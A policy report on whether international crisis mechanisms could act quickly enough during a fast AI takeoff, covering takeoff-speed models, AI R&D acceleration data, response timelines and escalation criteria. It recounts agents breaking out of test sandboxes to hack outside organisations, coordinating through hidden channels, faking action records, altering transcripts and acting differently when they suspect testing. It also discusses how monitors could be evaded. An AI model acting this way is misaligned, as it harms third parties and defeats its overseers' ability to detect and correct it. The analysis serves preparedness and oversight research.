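# Whether international crisis mechanisms can act at the speed of a fast AI takeoff

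## What a fast AI takeoff is and what acting in time would mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than all of humanity together. Nobody knows whether one will happen or how long it would take. Governments could regulate a takeoff lasting decades much as they regulate other technologies. But if it took only days and the systems escaped human control during that time, governments would have to notice, understand what was happening and intervene before the systems became too capable to stop.

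A crisis mechanism is an arrangement, made before an emergency, that sets out who must be told, who may decide, and what they may do. International mechanisms mostly work through councils, committees and votes, which take time. Specialists disagree about whether any could keep up with a fast takeoff, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

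### Takeoff and its speeds

The usual vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He measures a takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult who has today's information and tools. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Between these points there may be what he calls the crossover, after which the system's own work, rather than people's work on it, drives most of its further improvement. How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so someone can think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

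Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try one policy after another. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could use existing institutions to deal with the problem but could not build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and he writes that "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place". At the slow end of that range, he allows for a human act like opening the "nuclear suitcase" from which a head of state can order a launch, but the act would have to be simple or planned beforehand.

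His reason for taking the short durations seriously rests on a schematic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system instead of from people, so effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If *I* is intelligence, *R* is a constant recalcitrance and *cI* is the effort, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*. The solution is exponential growth with a doubling time of *R* ln 2 / *c*, so halving recalcitrance halves the doubling time. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative, since nobody has settled how to measure intelligence or design effort. It shows how an explosion could arise but not how long it would take.

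Later writers chose different start and end points. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test, recorded by the research group AI Impacts, under which a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His takeoff therefore ends about where Bostrom's begins. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from an "automated coder", a system able to replace a project's entire coding staff, and counts a takeoff as fast if superintelligence follows in under a year.

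An eleven-month takeoff is thus fast to a forecaster in 2025 but moderate to Bostrom. For judging crisis mechanisms, a sensible threshold lies between their definitions: a takeoff is fast if AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within hours, days or a few months. In that time governments can use what they already have but can hardly draft, sign and ratify anything new. Economic tests are less useful here because AI systems could escape control well before they visibly affected world output.

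### Loss of control

A fast takeoff would become an emergency if people lost control of AI systems, but it could also stay under human direction throughout. Definitions of loss of control also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be no clear path to regaining control, whether because people passively ceded it or because AI systems actively undermined it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, centres its definition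 on the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous system.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of such definitions and finds no consensus. Among the loosest it cites is one in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which extends to a system that "operates beyond the scope intended". An ordinary software fault might meet that definition. The paper instead proposes a scale with three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm too small to count as a national-level event in the US government's risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the highest possible severity, with human extinction as the standard example.

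Crisis mechanisms are useful only in the bounded range between deviation and extinction. Engineers can handle a deviation, and an extinction leaves nobody to respond. A definition of loss of control that requires irreversibility is therefore a poor one for planners, because any response would come too late. A more useful definition is that AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop the systems.

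*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental from adversarial cases. In an accidental case, many automated systems might interact faster than people can supervise them, and the trouble ends once someone disconnects them from each other. In an adversarial case, the AI system adapts to the response. It may leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices, deceive the people hunting for it, and start up again when they relax their measures.

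### The response chain

Five steps lie between an event and an effective response. Someone has to detect a sign of trouble, confirm that it is real, notify whoever has the power to act, decide what to do, and carry the decision out. The time available for all this is the window of action, which runs from the first usable warning to the moment after which intervention no longer works. A response comes in time only if

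*t*(detect) + *t*(confirm) + *t*(notify) + *t*(decide) + *t*(carry out) < *W*

where *W* is the window. The clock starts when a usable sign exists, whether or not anyone has seen it, so the first term includes every hour that the sign sits unread in a log.

Speeding up a vote can make little difference, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the window for acting is 72 hours, and detection takes 40 hours, confirmation 24, notification 4, the decision 10 and the shutdown 12. The response takes 90 hours, which is 18 too many. Even with an instant decision, it would take 80 hours and still fail. If the other four steps already fill the window, no voting rule can make the response fast enough. The steps to shorten in this example are detection and confirmation, which reforming the UN Security Council would not speed up.

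The sum is a simplification, because steps can overlap. A government can warn others while its engineers are still confirming the problem, and operators can prepare a shutdown before anyone orders it. The total time then depends on the slowest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before it.

Each countermeasure also has its own window in which it can work. Switching off a data centre works until the system has copied itself somewhere else. Cutting a country's networks into segments may work for longer. The most drastic measures Gruetzemacher describes would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Delay therefore rules out the least damaging options first and leaves decision-makers with measures they will be far more reluctant to authorise.

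Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment from neutralization. Containment halts the incident by depriving the AI system of the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate at scale. Neutralization removes the threat permanently. Only containment has to happen before the window closes, provided that nobody lifts it before neutralization is complete.

There is no direct way to measure when the window for acting closes. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American policy organisation, presents a scale of five severity levels, on which an incident moves from the third level to the fourth when people can no longer reverse the situation. That describes the end of the window well, but an observer may not know during an incident whether that point has passed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may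 fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, and they found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

The window for action can differ in length from the takeoff. A six-month takeoff could leave only days to act if the first usable sign came late or the system copied itself early. The window could also open before the takeoff begins. Bostrom notes that an outsider might step in at that stage if it believed a project was close to success.

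### Five kinds of arrangement

Designers of a crisis mechanism can attack different terms of the inequality, and the proposals fall into five kinds.

A standing body is a permanent international organisation or council with an emergency procedure, such as the Security Council. The strengths of standing bodies are legitimacy and wide membership. How quickly the Security Council and the World Health Organization act has varied a good deal with the emergency. Under pre-delegated authority, states or legislatures grant a named person or office, in advance, the power to act in a defined emergency, so a human still makes the decision but does not have to wait for a meeting.

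An automatic trigger goes further by putting a measure into effect when a stated condition is met, without anyone having to decide. Stock exchanges use such triggers to halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors use them to shut down. Gruetzemacher favours these circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, and thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty. For adversarial cases, he wants deliberate, authorised escalation with continued verification, because the opponent adapts.

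A small-group channel is a direct line or agreed procedure among the few states that host most of the world's advanced compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. It shortens notification, and may shorten confirmation if the states trust one another's evidence. Unilateral action is action by one state, without international authorisation, against a data centre at home or abroad. It needs no agreement, so it is potentially the quickest arrangement, but it is also the most dangerous if the target is in another nuclear-armed state.

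These can be combined. A treaty could set up an automatic trigger, and a government could order a shutdown at home while its officials explained the shutdown over a hotline.

### Where people disagree

The most pessimistic view is that multilateral bodies would be useless in a fast takeoff. Bostrom's account implies this for the shortest takeoffs, because he expects too little time for news to spread or for anyone to respond meaningfully. His argument applies equally to national cabinets and the United Nations. Writers on AI safety forums add a political objection, which is that either China or the United States could veto Security Council action against its own AI projects. That objection would apply even if the takeoff took months.

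Others argue that institutions can act quickly if they deliberate beforehand. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that organisations can activate their own protocols without waiting for states to agree. It cites the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, as an example. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Gomez and Machado, proposes criteria for escalating an incident across borders. It recommends escalating a few types of event immediately, including a developer's loss of control over its model, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to respond and no single party can see the whole course of the incident. This saves time on confirmation but causes more false alarms. Even with such protocols, an international office might alert every government within an hour but have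 no power to switch anything off.

Chatham House (2026) observes in a separate report that durable international regimes have seldom come from foresight. The Chernobyl accident led to nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board. An AI crisis might likewise lead governments to cooperate for a brief period. But this pattern requires a first disaster mild enough to learn from, and a fast takeoff might not include one.

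A third camp would rely on the states that host the compute rather than on international bodies. Bostrom suggests that in a moderate takeoff, intelligence agencies might already be watching the leading projects, and the host state or a dominant foreign power could nationalise a project or shut it down. Some host states have begun to plan for emergencies at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The case for relying on host states is strong while the AI system is still in known data centres, but it weakens once copies have spread abroad. As Gruetzemacher notes, a state must then either coordinate with other states or violate their sovereignty.

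The last group rejects the premise of a fast takeoff. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a leap from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman AI within days or hours "simply absurd", because science and engineering do not work on such timescales. The essay allows that human-level AI might change this to some degree. That concedes much of the point, since a takeoff by definition begins after AI reaches that level. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, contains a more damaging criticism. It breaks his argument into ten steps and identifies the weakest as the claim that rapid progress at around human level will either become explosive by itself or soon reach the crossover. In the discussion below the guide, a participant doubts one of Bostrom's main sources of sudden gains, a human-level system reading through a great library for the first time, because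 developers would surely have used that text earlier in its development. Large language models have confirmed this, as they learn from internet text long before they approach human ability. The guide also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, and the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes to limit what faster thinking can achieve.

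These objections apply mostly to takeoffs lasting hours, and much less to those lasting months. Some simulations by the AI Futures Project produce takeoffs of months, although in others the acceleration fizzles out. The IST paper is sceptical for a different reason. It predicts that people will lose control gradually, as models first withhold information, then mislead, then act against human intentions while appearing normal most of the time. If that is right, international action would usually fail because nobody recognised warning signs that had been there for months, and seldom because of a council vote.

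## How much time a fast takeoff would leave

Nobody can tell a government in advance how long it will have to act, but forecasters have modelled the length of the takeoff in which it would have to do so. Their estimates depend mostly on how much AI systems could speed up AI research once they do all of it themselves. Until recently, forecasters had to rely almost entirely on theory to judge this, but by November 2026 there was some evidence from inside AI companies.

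### How AI could speed up its own development

AI researchers think of changes to algorithms and training data, write code, run experiments on expensive chips and judge the results. If AI systems take over more of this work, research goes faster and produces better systems, which do the next round of research faster still. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes this software loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI builds more of them. The software loop matters most for crisis planning because it needs no new factories and could run inside existing data centres, so satellite photographs would show nothing new.

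Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that systems able to do all AI research could start a runaway loop of self-improvement without any additional chips. They consider three obstacles that might prevent it. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, training a system from scratch takes months, and many improvements need expensive experiments. From evidence on how research effort has improved algorithms, they conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. They think developers might also find ways around the other two obstacles.

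However, a feedback loop does not necessarily accelerate. Compound interest is a feedback loop, but at a fixed rate the balance takes as long to double the tenth time as it did the first. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines the general conditions under which such loops accelerate. In the simplest model of AI research, whether progress accelerates depends on one number.

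### Why the doublings could get shorter

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let *C* be cumulative research input, which is all the research effort so far. Suppose each doubling of *C* yields *r* doublings of *S*. If both start at 1, then

S = C^r

Suppose also that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as good then lets those chips do twice as much research per day. To double *S*, *C* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But that research now arrives twice as fast. Therefore

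length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(-(r-1)/r)

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes 90 days, the next three take 64, 45 and 32 days. The lengths form a geometric series that adds up to 90 / (1 − 0.707), or about 307 days. Mathematically, software quality becomes infinite at that point, but physical limits would stop the process earlier.

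Progress is fairly ordinary for most of those 307 days. The first four doublings, which make the software 16 times better, take three-quarters of the time. The fourteenth doubling is the first to take less than a day, and only about three and a half days remain when it starts. The takeoff lasts ten months if measured from the first doubling, but someone who noticed only the end would say it took days or hours.

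The length of a takeoff depends heavily on *r*. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take at different values of *r* if the first doubling took 90 days.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 298 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 32 days | 565 days |
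| 1 | 1 | 90 days | 900 days |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 428 days | about 6 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 126 years | 252 years |

When *r* is below 1, research gets harder faster than the AI researchers improve. Progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

The length of the first doubling also matters, because every figure in the table scales with it. Replacing human researchers with AI might itself make research many times faster, before any feedback. If the first doubling took 10 days, a thousandfold improvement would take only about eight months even with *r* = 0.8. A planner therefore cannot rule out a fast takeoff by showing only that *r* is less than 1.

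### Forecasts of a takeoff's length

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put probabilities on a fuller version of this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They start from AI that can fully automate AI research and assume that this initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a central estimate of about 1.2, and assume a limit on how good software can become. They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

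The 20% figure is probably more relevant to a crisis mechanism. Three years of progress in one would greatly strain governments, but it might not take AI from human level to vastly superhuman. Both estimates rest largely on judgement. The range for *r* extends well to either side of 1, so the data behind it do not show whether each doubling would take less or more time than the last.

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional American company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. Those nine months are close to the 307 days in the example above, but only by coincidence, since the 90-day doubling was an arbitrary choice. In both accounts, most of the change in capability comes near the end.

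### The case for a slower takeoff

The best argument for a slower takeoff is that research also needs compute for experiments. The simple model assumes that doubling research labour doubles research, even though the chips available for experiments have not increased. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling labour alone raises research input by a factor of only √2, and the ratio between successive doubling times becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2). With *r* = 2, this ratio is 1, so every doubling takes 90 days. Growth is then steady and exponential, whereas the simple model produced an explosion in ten months with the same *r*. Doubling times shrink only if *r* is above 2.

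Better algorithms can partly offset this, because they also reduce the compute that experiments need. But some discoveries may work only at large scale. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that algorithmic progress might be much slower if it depended on methods that emerge only as training runs grow. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not find these methods through more research effort alone.

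Training time also slows a takeoff. In the example with *r* = 2, the third doubling takes 45 days, which is shorter than a training run lasting months. To keep that pace, developers would have to shorten their runs or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. They already do some of both, but nobody knows whether they could continue through ten doublings.

Automation is also uneven. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that faster coding can raise output only by a limited amount if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of a team's time, making it instantaneous would at most double the team's output. A takeoff like the one in the simple model requires AI to do all the work, including choosing which ideas to test.

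### What the companies' figures show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the fullest measurement so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR staff access to internal data and interviews over eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

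METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working without human help could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

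These figures are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Success on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. That evidence apparently also suggested acceleration, since *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

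Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubled pace of capability progress implies a roughly tenfold increase in research labour, with wide uncertainty. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must have risen by the square of that, four to nine times. The requirement rises further as problems get harder. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold increase.

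Cotra finds this alarming because a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A sceptic could use the same arithmetic to argue that if doubling the pace takes ten times the labour, limited compute and diminishing returns are already cancelling out most of the benefit of extra labour.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when automation could plausibly explain the increase. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended version of the same filing that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and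 its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A threshold that includes expected progress gives earlier warning than one based only on observed results, which matters if governments want to use it as a trigger.

OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's AI agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of those to write the code that runs and serves finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still described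 humans as central to AI development. These rates show that parts of AI research are being automated rapidly, but a model of the whole research loop must also account for the hardest parts.

Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, finds that progress sped up on three of four measures relative to a steady trend from 2023 onward. The cause appears to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress once, whereas a feedback loop of AI improving AI would keep speeding it up.

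METR's report changed forecasters' minds by different amounts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that METR's figures imply a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The methods behind this forecast give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

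Davidson changed his view less. He thinks the evidence counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The evidence does not test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but writes that "it could still go either way". His seems the better reading of the public evidence, because one doubling of the pace would look the same whether it was the early part of an explosion or a single step up to a new plateau.

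### When the early months would go unseen

If doubling times shrink gradually, governments should have months of accelerating progress in which to prepare, even if the last doublings take only hours. But they can prepare only if someone outside the developer can see that early progress.

Secrecy is the most ordinary reason international crisis mechanisms might not act in time. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from Anthropic's released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models' scores are included. Publication also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold,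 though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later.

Such a delay matters little at the start of a takeoff and a great deal near the end. In the example with *r* = 2, when 30 days remain, the developer's software is about 105 times better than at the start. An outside observer whose information is 90 days old would see an improvement of between six and seven times. Measurement may also become less reliable when it matters most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

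A sudden discovery could remove the early months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant AI help, and kept the details secret. Nobody could have predicted that jump from trends in automation. If a discovery delivered the first four doublings of the example at once and left the later ones as hard as before, the time remaining would fall from 307 days to 77.

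The early part of a takeoff might also go unmeasured. A secret government project would have no reason to publish benchmark scores. An AI system could conceivably do research on itself without its developer's knowledge, or perform below its ability in tests. A secret project or hidden research by an AI would still need a great many chips, so neither would be easy to hide completely, but a state that relied on companies' published figures would miss them.

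### How the window differs from the takeoff

Even if AI progress visibly accelerated for months, governments would have less time than that to act. Rising benchmark scores are a sign that a takeoff may be coming, which is a good reason to prepare, but they do not show that anyone has lost control. Few officials would shut down a large company because of rapid research progress alone.

Suppose in the 307-day example a system first leaves signs of evading its overseers on day 250 and copies itself to computers abroad on day 262. If containment depends on stopping it before it spreads, the window is 12 days, even though the takeoff lasts ten months and continues for more than six weeks after the system spreads. If a week passes before anyone reads the logs, 5 days are left. In *AI 2027*, the public learns from a leaked memo in October, about two months before superintelligence, that the company's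 newest system appears to be working against its makers.

The window could also outlast the takeoff. A system that became superintelligent in a single data centre, with no copies elsewhere and no control over its own power supply, might remain stoppable for a while. How long would depend on its access to networks and to people it could persuade, and none of these models covers those factors.

The speed of the takeoff does affect how much the software improves during a delay within the window. The invented response in the previous section took 90 hours from the first sign to the shutdown. If it began 30 days before the example ends, the software would be about 1.3 times better by the time the shutdown took effect. If it began 5 days before the end, the software would be 16 times better, and officials would be carrying out a plan they had made for a much weaker system.

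## Finding out and confirming that control has been lost

In the invented response in the first section, detection and confirmation took 64 of the 72 available hours. In real incidents in 2026, developers took between nine days and about three months to discover what their systems had done. In each incident, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself) did something to another organisation's computers that its developer had not intended. The damage was small and none of the agents was close to superintelligence, but these cases are still the best evidence of how soon a developer notices that its systems have gone beyond their instructions, and how soon it tells anyone who could act.

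### From the event to the first notice

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the affected organisation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics service | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
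| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic had evidence of the earliest Claude break-in for about three months before anyone looked at it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. It went through 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

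The Philadelphia case was minor, but the police did not hear of it for 81 days. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates this kind of behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins.

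The Australian case shows how long each step can take when a government is the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the hack, following a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days after that, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

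The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened and nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told reporters about it (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). An international council able to vote within an hour would have saved almost no time, because nobody who could have called a vote knew about the breach during those 92 days.

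Nobody treated the Medicare breach as an emergency, and officials would presumably have moved faster during the last nine days if people's lives had been at stake. Urgency would have done little to shorten the 54 days before that, because nobody had noticed the breach yet.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes several warnings the company had beforehand. The agents that broke in were taking cybersecurity tests in a sandbox meant to cut them off from the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Since May, agents in various runs had been leaving notes for one another on that server, and these grew into an improvised message board.

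By 26 May some agents had exploited a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. The staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the server, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

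OpenAI had 46 days from 26 May to prevent the break-in, 14 days from the first alert and 6 from the second. Throughout that time, its senior staff did not realise that they had a decision to make. Responders repaired each fault as an ordinary security problem, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

The last stage was much faster. The agents went from controlling a single process on Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. When a new alert came on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to stop the tests and find evidence linking its agents to the break-in. That is quick for a large organisation, but nearly twice as long as the agents had needed.

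This resembles the takeoff in the previous section, where most of the time passed before anything dramatic happened. A mechanism that could recognise the earlier signs would have had weeks to act, instead of the hours left once the dramatic stage began.

### Why capable systems are hard to watch

One obstacle is the number of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in one run, for cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. An automated monitor that caught all four real cases but wrongly flagged one transcript in a million would produce about 481 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. If each alarm took an analyst an hour to check, a team of 20 would need about 24 hours.

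These error rates are invented, but any monitor for a very rare event faces the same difficulty. A stricter monitor reduces the time spent confirming alarms but misses more real cases. Running the monitor continuously helps because the alarms then arrive a few at a time, and analysts can clear them before a crisis.

Agents may also hide what they are doing. In the Hugging Face incident, agents at one point passed messages in folder names, where a person checking the contents of files would not have seen them. US Representative Casar's office wrote in a letter to OpenAI that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board. According to the letter, investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter transcripts, and none of the agents alerted a human. If agents can edit a log, the absence of suspicious entries is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

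A model's beliefs about its situation make its behaviour harder to interpret. In Anthropic's three incidents, the instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. At one point, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that it might be on the real internet and that, if so, its planned attack would be wrong. It then rejected this conclusion, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

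A reviewer reading such a transcript must decide whether the model is attacking someone or doing an exercise as instructed, and the model's own reasoning may be wrong about which. A worse problem for anyone relying on tests to predict behaviour is that a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so good results would give little assurance about what it does elsewhere. A government therefore learns less from a developer's test scores as models get better at telling tests from real use.

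Much of this is arguably fixable. Both companies had run the tests without the safeguards they apply to released products, to measure what the models could do, and both believe those safeguards would have caught the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected access to the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This could cut detection time from months to seconds for signs that developers know to look for.

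Monitoring would be less dependable in a takeoff. The most capable systems would probably be internal research models, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and developers have reasons to run those with fewer restrictions. A system much more capable than the monitor might also find a way around it that its designers had not thought of.

Even if a developer detects a problem at once, a government has to decide whether to believe its account. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, complained that OpenAI had given two outside auditors, METR and Redwood Research, data on only one week of the agents' activity and had restricted their access in other ways. The first known breach of OpenAI's internet boundary came more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so one week of records would leave out much of what a government would want to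 know. Auditors would need to have access before an emergency, because negotiating it during one would delay confirmation.

### Deciding what to escalate

When someone does find a problem, they need a rule for deciding whether it concerns other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. An assessor takes the criteria in order:

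1. **Causation.** Did an AI system contribute to the event? The assessor can answer with different degrees of confidence.
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the case, as it may for military systems?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did the AI give assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model? Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them can run a copy.
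4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a single incident.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containment require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor considers separately whether people can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society.
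8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The main rule is

escalate if criterion 3 applies, or if harm ≥ level 4 and criterion 6 applies

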